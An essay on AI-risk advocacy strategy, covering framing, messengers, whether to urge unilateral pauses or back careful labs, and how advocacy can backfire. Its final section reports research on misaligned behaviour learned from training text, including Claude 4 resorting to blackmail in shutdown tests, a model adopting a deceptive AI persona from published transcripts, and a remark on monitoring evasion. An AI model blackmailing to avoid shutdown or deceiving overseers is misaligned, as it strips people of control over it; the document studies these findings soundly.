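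Making a danger feel personal doesn't reliably increase support for policies to address it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on dangers other than AI, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and one on cyberattacks against satellites (894 people). Some participants used an AI system to write a story about how the event would affect their own lives. Others read a professionally written story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated. Personal stories made the dangers feel closer than professional ones did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, and the science funding result was not distinguishable from chance when compared with unrelated writing.

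The researchers had expected views on satellites to change more because the subject is less polarised. People who knew little about a subject also tended to change their views more. Minds may therefore become harder to change on AI as people hear more about it and the parties take sides.

Some policies also divide the people advocates recruit. If a full stop to AI development caused a recession, people who had joined to protect their jobs might be the first to oppose it, while those who feared extinction would still think it was worthwhile. An advocate who wants a pause therefore needs supporters who understand why it might be justified despite the economic harm. Audits and incident reports are less likely to divide supporters because they threaten fewer jobs.

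In Britain, advocates may also be able to win support by appealing to resentment of powerful companies. *UK Compass* tested several ways of presenting AI regulation, and only "reining in billionaire tech power" appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. But these voters, like the populist campaign groups, might be satisfied if the AI companies changed owners.

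### Who should deliver the warning?

There is less good evidence about messengers than about messages, because most tests change both at once. One of the Existential Risk Observatory's most effective videos was a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking. One reader credited Hawking's reputation, but another replied that the clip was mostly an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results. *AI X-risk in the news* suggests that reputable outlets may raise concern more. An item from The Economist raised median concern by over 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, but that may be because the article was better, not because of the outlet.

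Company insiders have an advantage because they know what the companies are building. But in Seismic's survey of five countries, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. A chief executive's warning therefore invites more suspicion than a resignation letter from someone like Jacob Coxon.

Parents have been the most powerful messengers on chatbot risks. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news of Adam Raine's suicide broke. His parents' loss gives them authority on what a chatbot can do to a teenager, but not on whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

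Clergy have been tested less than the other messengers usually proposed. Religious leaders, including Pope Leo XIV, have spoken about AI and human dignity, and they can reach people who distrust both scientists and technology companies. Research going back to the 1940s has found that respected people in a community often influence voters more than the mass media do. That is a good reason to try local ministers, doctors and teachers, though it doesn't show that they would change minds about AI risk.

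Politicians can turn a warning into a law, but listeners also associate them with a party. Some advocates similarly worry that their own side's warnings put other people off because they come mostly from white, male technical experts. Surveys don't support this very well, since women have supported a pause and regulation more than men have.

To measure a speaker's effect separately from the effect of the message, researchers need to keep the words the same and vary only the speaker. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* showed American voters quotations from Sam Altman and other public figures without their names, so that voters would judge only the words. Adding the names for a random half of the voters would have measured how much the speaker mattered.

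A fuller experiment could test two versions of a paragraph, one about extinction and one about children, and attribute each to a scientist, a former employee, a priest, a parent, a senator from the reader's own party, a senator from the other party, or nobody. That makes 14 groups. At about 300 people per group, roughly the number Ashkinaze and colleagues used, the experiment would need about 4,200 participants, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their largest experiment. Asking participants to sign a real petition at the end would show which combination of source and message made people act.

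## Should advocates urge AI companies to stop, or back the more careful ones?

Most advocates who fear loss of control would like every leading AI company and country to pause together. In late 2026 they disagreed about what to ask for in the meantime. Some wanted companies to stop on their own and employees to resign, whatever competitors did. Others wanted the most careful companies to stay ahead so that they would have time to make the most dangerous systems safe. Which approach is better depends mainly on how likely humanity is to survive without a global pause, and on whether loud demands make a pause more likely.

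### Alexander's objection to stopping alone

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, coined the name SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") in a post called "Against SURA". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his definition in a reply. Under SURA, companies that worry about alignment must stop even if they expect others to race on without them. Employees who worry about it should quit, even if they do alignment research and think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that worry about it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if rivals such as China don't. Alexander complains that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

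He compares two other plans. Plan A is a negotiated global pause. The label comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project called for the United States and China to pause training frontier models until alignment research had made enough progress, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Plan C is the fallback if that fails. As Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the careful companies widen their lead over the others, then agree to pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

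Alexander prefers Plan A and wants advocates to keep working for it. But he thinks it will probably fail, and that much of our chance of survival therefore comes from Plan C, which depends on people inside the leading companies who understand the danger. If they all resign, he argues, the people who never worried will build superintelligence.

By Zvi's account, Alexander also thinks that SURA makes a global pause less likely. Alexander's older dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, suggests one way this could happen. In it, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China pause together and inspect each other's data centres, but the opponent doesn't listen and keeps shouting that America can't pause alone. If advocates adopted SURA, the opponent would be right that they wanted a unilateral pause.

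Recent diplomacy supports Alexander's pessimism about Plan A. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's September summit produced no agreement to slow AI down, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. Trump wrote during the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. More than 20 countries signed a letter asking the United Nations to explore an international institution for AI, but a pause would depend on the United States and China.

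### When to resign and when to stay

Zvi agrees that Plan A will probably fail and that many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but doubts that every person or group has to. He mainly disagrees about who has to justify themselves. He thinks someone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He doesn't accept the excuse that someone else would build it anyway, because anyone whose harmful work has competitors could use it. Zvi was appalled that Alexander compared building frontier AI to using it, since a customer only adds a little revenue while a researcher makes the dangerous thing itself.

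Zvi also distinguishes between everyone following SURA and one more person doing so. Plan C would collapse if every careful researcher left, but a few resignations might help it, perhaps by showing managers that they lose staff when they break safety promises. He thinks hardly anyone holds the full version of SURA that Alexander attacks.

The case for resigning is strongest for people like Jacob Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. It is weaker for alignment researchers, because Plan C depends on their work and their replacements may care less. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, makes no exception for them. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said on Liron Shapira's programme, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. The best argument for her view is that worried employees make their employer respectable.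 Shapira had made that point about Anthropic as a whole a year earlier, saying that if it builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

Zvi thinks resigning and raising the alarm obviously works, and Democrats were demanding new AI rules within days of Coxon's post. But The New Republic reports that Anthropic announced the same week that it had stopped suspected state-backed groups and criminals from using its models to develop biological weapons. That news would have alarmed politicians even without Coxon's post. Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma had also resigned with public warnings, and far less happened. A public resignation can work, but a researcher thinking of leaving should probably expect a response closer to the one Sharma got.

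Employees can also warn the public without quitting. Evan Hubinger confirmed Coxon's claim while leading alignment science at Anthropic, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). Speaking out while still employed gives up much less of what Plan C needs. But it works only while employers tolerate it, and they haven't always tolerated criticism even from former employees. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of putting secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and dropping them only after OpenAI was criticized for the same practice.

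### Trusting the careful companies

Plan C works only if the careful companies have a long enough lead and use it well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Alexander he found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Zvi adds that the companies might fail even if alignment is solvable, because their current work isn't good enough. He also rejects the idea that AI models inherit some human virtue by learning to imitate people, which he takes to be Alexander's main reason for optimism.

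Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds, using Alexander's own earlier writing. In the 2010s Alexander argued that people should rely on methods such as open debate, which favour whoever is right, and avoid methods such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin connects this with the golden rule, that we should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails his test because it calls for whoever considers themselves the good guys to build the dangerous technology first, and every company can consider itself the good guys.

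The industry's history supports him. Some of OpenAI's early backers distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction. Each new company became another competitor in the race.

Alexander could reply that the golden rule doesn't help much once a pause has failed, because someone will then be first and it should be someone careful. A global pause also requires trusting a small group to enforce it. The newsletter Dossier, which is hostile to both camps, complains that each wants a few enlightened people to take charge of everyone else. This complaint is unfair to advocates who want elected governments to decide, but Buterin's argument counts against any plan in which those with power over AI answer to nobody.

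On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a short "MisAnthropic statement" questioning whether the company could be trusted. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accused the company of weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that suited it. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and called on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

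The charge about commitments mainly concerns a change in February, when Anthropic dropped a promise not to go ahead without certain safeguards. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company will consider delaying if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, which is the reasoning behind Plan C. The charge about lobbying is less clear-cut, because Anthropic cautiously approved of California's SB 1047 and later openly supported SB 53.

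Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but Dario Amodei had already answered a similar list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises his reply. Amodei listed things that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying Claude Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and clashing with the Pentagon. Zvi agreed that they had, but thought Anthropic had been forced into several of them. A week after the statement, while answering rival executives, Amodei conceded that AI's ability to improve itself might need limits but didn't say where they should be, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend* (2026).

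Warning about AI while building it is not necessarily hypocritical, because someone can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everyone and that a careless company will build it if a careful one doesn't. A better test of a careful company is whether it gives up some of its lead to work on safety, and Anthropic has poor incentives to do so. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's share filing presented Claude's help in building the next Claude as a "virtuous cycle" that could give the company an advantage. In September its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said that "you can't do safety from second place". If that is true, each month spent on safety risks the lead that safety depends on, so the company may never think it is the right time to stop.

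The list of signatories was impressive but didn't point to a remedy. It included Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone; Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist; and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose doubts about AI danger Alexander had attacked in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. They can agree that Anthropic's actions don't match its words, but Soares wants it to stop building, while a sceptic might be satisfied if it dropped its warnings. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded xAI, a competitor. The statement didn't ask investors to do anything specific, and they bought $81.3 billion of shares.

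### A pause with conditions

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied that Alexander's objections don't apply to a conditional, limited pause. A company doesn't give up any of its lead by promising to stop only if its rivals do, so the promise can't weaken Plan C. If every company made that promise, the result would be close to Plan A.

Protesters had asked for this outside AI companies' offices in March 2026. Alexander called the request reasonable in *Open Thread 424* (2026), but thought it so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mostly raise awareness. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had come close to agreeing. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would join, he answered "I think so", according to Shapira's *Special Report*.

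Such promises are weak because they require no action until everyone else has made them, and someone must then check that the others have really stopped. Companies can also set conditions that let them loosen their safety rules. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

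A company can also limit how long it pauses. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and move dozens of staff to work on security, monitoring and safeguards. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might last longer, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic did this alone, as SURA demands, but it kept its staff and most of its lead, as Plan C requires. Its share price rose 8 per cent that day, so investors don't seem to have minded, perhaps because Anthropic loses little by waiting six weeks. A delay of that length also gives researchers little time to solve alignment.

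### Which estimates decide the answer

Some invented numbers show where the two sides really differ. Suppose that AI turns out safely 90 per cent of the time after a global pause. With quiet pressure, there is a 10 per cent chance of a pause, and AI turns out safely half the time without one. Loud demands to stop and resign raise the chance of a pause to 15 per cent, but careful people leave the companies, so the chance of safety without a pause falls to 45 per cent. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then:

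Quiet: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.54

Loud: 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 0.52

Quiet pressure wins narrowly. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest.

| Invented assumption | Safe outcome, quiet | Safe outcome, loud |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| Loud pressure raises the chance of a pause to 25% | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Loud pressure lowers safety without a pause only to 48% | 54.0% | 54.3% |
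| Loud pressure makes companies more careful, so safety without a pause rises to 52% | 54.0% | 57.7% |
| Safety without a pause is 80% with quiet pressure, 72% with loud | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| Safety without a pause is 5% with quiet pressure, 4.5% with loud | 13.5% | 17.3% |

With the starting numbers, loud pressure breaks even only if it doubles the chance of a pause, to 20 per cent, or if it reduces safety if there is no pause by no more than about 2.4 points. Nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely, so the calculation can't settle the dispute.

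It does explain why people who agree about the effects of loud pressure can disagree about whether to use it. Loud pressure is worthwhile if the extra chance of a pause, times how much safer a pause makes us, is greater than the chance that no pause comes despite the pressure, times the safety lost in that case. Someone as pessimistic as Eliezer Yudkowsky is close to the last row and has almost no safety to lose. Even if loud pressure reduced that 5 per cent to zero, the two strategies would tie. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 per cent and thinks a very good version of Plan C would work more than 90 per cent of the time, so he is closer to the row above, where there is a lot to lose.

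The 90 per cent figure is also open to challenge. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *This Time Is Always Different* that we learn about AI mostly by using it, so a pause would teach us little. He also argues that committees with the power to block a change usually block it indefinitely. If he is right about how we learn, a pause is less valuable, and so is campaigning for one.

The calculation leaves out any duty not to take part. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to risk everyone's life without asking them will resign regardless of what the table shows, just as someone might refuse to help with an unjust war that would happen anyway.

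### Do radicals help moderates?

Research on other movements offers some evidence about how radical demands affect support for milder ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines called this the radical flank effect in the 1980s. Radicals can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they can give opponents a way to discredit the whole movement. Haines studied the funding of American civil rights groups from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside donations to moderate groups grew as radical groups became more prominent. His study covers one movement in one period, and the moderates were also winning support through their own efforts.

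Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. Reading about a radical group made people more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from radical aims alone. SURA combines a radical aim with mild tactics, since writing a resignation letter harms no one, so the experiments are weaker evidence for it than they might seem.

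In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and found that those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also felt more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no control group, so something else in the news could have increased both awareness and support.

In both the experiments and the British study, the moderates were not the radicals' target. Just Stop Oil did not accuse Friends of the Earth of causing climate change. But the signatories of the MisAnthropic statement attacked the company that Plan C's supporters most want in the lead. Elmore has called Joe Carlsmith, who recently joined Anthropic, a "sellout". She has also accused Zvi of something close to regulatory capture, though he defends much of what she wants.

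Loud demands may also affect senators and alignment researchers differently. The research gives some reason to think that a senator who hears calls to shut down the industry may find compulsory audits moderate by comparison. But an alignment researcher who is called a sellout may stop listening to advocates altogether, although none of these studies measured people in her position. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Gizmodo that groups that privately agreed with the MisAnthropic statement had refused to sign it because they feared for their relationships or their funding, Exame reports.

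## How can advocacy damage its own cause?

Advocates can persuade people that AI is dangerous and still make it harder to do anything about the danger. They can stake their credibility on a predicted date, tie the issue to one party, ally with people who have different goals, or help the companies they warn about. They might even teach AI to turn on people by writing about AI that does. Partisanship has the clearest precedent, in American climate politics. Researchers have most directly tested the idea that such writing could influence AI, though it sounds the strangest.

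### When 2027 passes

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will escape human control by the end of 2027, and it doesn't happen. Bayes' rule tells us how much less we should trust her. Say we began by thinking it equally likely that she is well calibrated, so that things she calls 20 per cent likely happen 20 per cent of the time, or that she is an alarmist, and they happen only 2 per cent of the time. An uneventful 2027 had an 80 per cent chance if she is calibrated and a 98 per cent chance if she is an alarmist. The probability that she is calibrated is now

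(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.45

So our trust should fall from 50 per cent to 45. If she had said 90 per cent, it should fall to about 9. After five unrelated 20 per cent forecasts that all failed, it should be about 27 per cent.

Audiences tend to judge forecasts harshly because they remember the event and forget the probability. In 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29 per cent chance of winning and The Huffington Post gave him 2 per cent, yet many people later said that both had got it wrong. People who forecast human extinction have a further problem. Nobody would survive to credit them if they were right, so their public record on extinction can only contain misses.

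Tornado warnings provide some evidence that false alarms can do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas that had recently had more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Those warnings are frequent and give no probability, so they are more like a campaigner's yearly predictions of doom than a forecaster's published odds.

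The title of *AI 2027* was easy to misread from the start. When it came out, 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely, but Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 and his co-authors' were later. When he moved his best guess to around 2030, people who knew only the title thought the prediction had failed. His group has since moved its forecasts earlier again. Each change was a reasonable response to evidence, but someone who sees only the headlines could easily conclude that the group is guessing.

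Forecasters could avoid the embarrassment of a missed date by not giving one, but a minister deciding whether to act this year needs to know roughly how long she has. Some forecasts also depend on what companies do. Eli Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if companies don't deliberately slow down. If companies do slow down, an uneventful year might mean that the warning worked, but forecasters may not get credit for it. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug, and when few computers failed on 1 January 2000, many people decided there had never been a problem.

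Advocates can check early whether a forecast is likely to hurt their credibility by asking readers what it said a week after they see it. If most remember "2027" and few remember the probability, advocates should expect to lose credibility in January 2028 if the predicted event hasn't happened. Paul Christiano's forecast of a "material risk of AI takeover" is especially vulnerable to this because it gives a deadline but no probability.

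### When one party owns the issue

In the late 1990s, about half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The scientific evidence had become stronger in the meantime. But Al Gore, a Democratic vice-president, had also become the issue's best-known champion, and groups with industry funding had spent years casting doubt on the science.

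Republicans may have grown sceptical about climate change as much by reacting against Democrats as by following their own leaders. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of climate coverage and found that Republican scepticism grew in response to what Democratic politicians said in the news. If they are right, vocal support from one party's politicians can make an issue partisan even when nobody in the other party attacks it.

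Bristow and colleagues use the politics of climate change and Covid-19 as warnings for AI. They worry about "sorting", in which people's opinions line up with their group's, so that knowing one opinion lets you guess the rest. Sorting leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who can explain one side to the other because they don't fit the stereotype of either. In American climate politics, breaking with their group also hurt such people politically. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his primary in 2010.

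The party gap on AI is still smaller than the one on global warming, but it has moved fast. In Pew's polls it swung by 20 points in the three years to 2026, while the gap on global warming took about a decade to grow by 35. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. It is encouraging that the parties have already swapped places once, which suggests that neither has a settled view. It is also encouraging that Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon are at least as alarmed as most Democrats.

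The Senate's 99–1 vote to protect state AI laws in July 2025 is weak evidence that senators will stay united on AI. In July 1997, senators voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Their agreement on what to reject did not keep climate change from dividing them later.

A party that adopts an issue can pass laws on it, but the other party may later undo them. Democrats passed the largest American climate law in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and three years later a Republican Congress repealed or cut short many of its tax credits. The risk of such a reversal is a serious problem for anyone who wants a pause in AI development, because other countries would need to believe that the pause will outlast the next election.

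A pollster could detect polarisation early by describing the same AI bill to Republican voters with a Republican sponsor, a Democratic sponsor or no sponsor, and repeating the test every year. If naming a Democratic sponsor lowers support by more each time, the issue is becoming partisan, as climate change did.

### Allies who want something else

Unions, child-safety groups and opponents of data centres have members in places where almost nobody has heard of alignment. Advocates who join them gain supporters, but they also tend to pick up their allies' arguments, some of which are weak. In her bestseller *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao compared the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile with that of a nearby town, but a confusion over units made the ratio about a thousand times too high. She corrected the figure after the blogger Andy Masley questioned it. Campaigners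 who had built a case on that comparison would have ended up defending a mistake about an issue that wasn't their main concern.

Advocates find it harder to correct a mistaken remedy than a mistaken figure. Germany's Green party grew partly out of protests against nuclear power, and its supporters stayed committed to closing reactors after climate change had become their most urgent cause. In April 2023, with Green ministers in office, Germany shut its last three reactors while coal still produced about a quarter of its electricity. An AI coalition built on stopping data centres could similarly have to oppose a treaty that allowed computing under strict inspection.

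Politicians can also give the advocates' allies what they want and the advocates nothing. In December 2025 Trump asked his staff to draft a national law that would override state AI laws. He made exceptions for laws on child safety and data-centre infrastructure, two of the subjects that angered the public most, but not for laws on catastrophic risk.

Advocates who fear loss of control have rarely won anything alone. The Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise with Ted Cruz because she thought it did too little for children and musicians. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill about mass casualties and cyberattacks. Blackburn and the union didn't have to believe in superintelligence to take these positions, and they didn't ask advocates to say anything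 untrue.

These alliances worked because each had a narrow aim that both sides wanted for its own sake. Before joining a broader one, advocates could write down which concession would satisfy each partner. If a company could satisfy most of the coalition without limiting its most capable models, advocates should expect to lose those partners soon after it does. It is also a bad sign if advocates start using arguments that wouldn't have convinced them a year earlier.

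### Warnings that help the companies

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American project that built one. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein later said that if he had known this, he would have done nothing.

Warnings about AI have already had a milder version of this effect. *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* links to a February 2023 post in which Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in human-level AI, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoys teasing his critics, so we should discount this a little, but some people did decide to build AI after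 hearing that it could be the most powerful technology in history.

The same page suggests *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He warned that superintelligence was close and dangerous, and concluded that the United States had to reach it before China. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build human-level AI. Nobody has shown that the essay caused the recommendation, and China had already announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. But a listener can accept everything an advocate says about how powerful AI will be and still conclude that we should build it faster.

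Companies can also conclude from warnings about AI that they should be the ones to build it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes executives who warn that their models could be catastrophic, then say they must build them quickly before someone worse does. It calls this "safety-washing". Critics cited by Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction helps such companies recruit. It probably does, since young engineers may find saving the world more exciting than improving a chatbot.

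Transformer's article also contains evidence against the theory that warnings are mainly advertising. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read research for unflattering implications, and a former researcher there said that optimistic claims had to meet a much lower standard than claims about the downsides. A company that thought alarming research was good publicity probably wouldn't discourage it. The likely explanation is that vague warnings about future models make a company look good, while specific findings about a current model do not. Advocates who want to avoid helping companies should therefore prefer specific findings.

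Rules can help large companies too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without any plot, because large companies can afford lawyers and paperwork that small ones can't. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites at first used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated. Google gained market share as a result, although the law was supposed to restrain companies like it.

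Advocates usually answer that their rules apply only to the largest developers. That protects start-ups, but not a company about to grow past the threshold. Incumbents also have more to lobby for under a licence that officials can refuse than under a duty to publish test results. The most useful sign of whether a bill favours large companies is how they respond to its final text. If they praised the idea but oppose the text, the bill probably binds them. If they helped to write it and only their smaller rivals object, advocates should check again whether it favours the large companies.

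The people who would have to raise the alarm may be slow to do so, because they often know the people they would be accusing. Transformer reports that many safety researchers in the San Francisco area have friends or partners at the leading companies, and that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer published this criticism even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

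### Can writing about rogue AI create it?

Language models learn from text, and a lot of text describes AI that lies to people and resists being switched off. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a model trained to predict such text may learn that AI behaves this way, and then behave this way itself. Turner wanted companies to test the idea and, if it held up, change their training data.

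A harmless experiment shows how this could work. Researchers trained a model on statements that a company called Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes this experiment and a more worrying case from the training of Claude 4. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because its training data included the transcripts. Turner still called the larger problem "pretty hypothetical" in an interview with Transformer.

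Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), varying only what the text said about AI. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents about AI behaving badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. They based one of the sample questions on a passage from *AI 2027*. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

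| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, which made no difference outside the scenarios they covered. The benefit lasted through the kind of further training that turns a model into an assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and these models were far too weak for a realistic test.

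OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a larger model and found mostly negative results. Researchers gave one copy of the model about 340 million tokens of good examples, another the same amount of bad examples, and a third neither, then trained all three to reason. On multiple-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues used, the copies ranked as expected, with the one given good examples best and the one given bad examples worst. In ordinary conversations, copies given either kind of document generally behaved at least as well as the copy given neither, and on one test the bad examples helped more. On tasks where the model acted by itself, the three averaged about the same. The researchers suggest that reading about misbehaviour in either kind of document may make it easier for a model to learn what to avoid.

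Anthropic is more convinced that the problem is real. Claude 4 was one of the models that had resorted to blackmail in shutdown tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Teaching Claude Why*, the research behind that statement. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet because its safety training had hardly covered tasks where it acts by itself. It misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude, which fits that explanation. They cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI. They didn't remove science fiction from the original text and train again, so the claim that it caused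 the blackmail remains an inference.

The most recent results suggest that what models learn from documents is easy to overwrite. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples where both approaches gave the same answer. It followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed just 164 of those examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A model trained to seek profit was also easy to redirect, so bad lessons may be as fragile as good ones, at least in this shipping task.

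None of this justifies asking people to write less about AI risk. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples to the main stage of training, which produced a rise of 6 points on some questions and none on others. A 1,000-word essay is roughly 1,300 tokens, so matching that amount would take almost 4 million essays, and one advocate's silence would have no measurable effect. Companies can filter the text, label it or add good examples to it. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples lowered the models' scores on tests of ability by only 2 to 4 points on average.

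Turner reached much the same view after Kokotajlo, who feared that people would use the idea to mock "silly doomers", asked him for a disclaimer. In an added heading, Turner told readers to "intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". But he also said that public discussion would have a downside if the effect turned out to be strong and most companies ignored it. A commenter replied that if ordinary internet text can make AI dangerous, we can only learn this by talking about it.

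Technical details are a partial exception. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI security, argues that if discussions of security measures were filtered out of training data, a misaligned AI would have to work out how to evade those measures itself and might make mistakes that expose it. Researchers who publish transcripts of misbehaving models, or explain how they monitor them, can block the programs that collect training data and ask companies to exclude their files. They should worry more if models start to copy particular published scenarios, as Claude 4 did, or if someone repeats the filtering experiment with a leading model and finds that filtering makes it behave better on real tasks.

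### Candour as a constraint

Most of these signs appear only after some damage is done. Advocates could avoid some of that damage by making only claims they would still defend if people believed them and acted on them. This works best as a rule they keep even when exaggerating looks useful.

Advocates can damage their cause by making claims without considering how listeners might act on them. Someone who says that AI will take over in 2027 should be comfortable if a listener stops paying into her pension. If he would tell her not to because he thinks the chance is 20 per cent, he should have said 20 per cent. A campaigner who tells a town that a data centre will drain its wells should be content if the company recycles its water and the town approves the building. Anyone who tells senators that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world should consider that they will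 probably want their own country to build it first.

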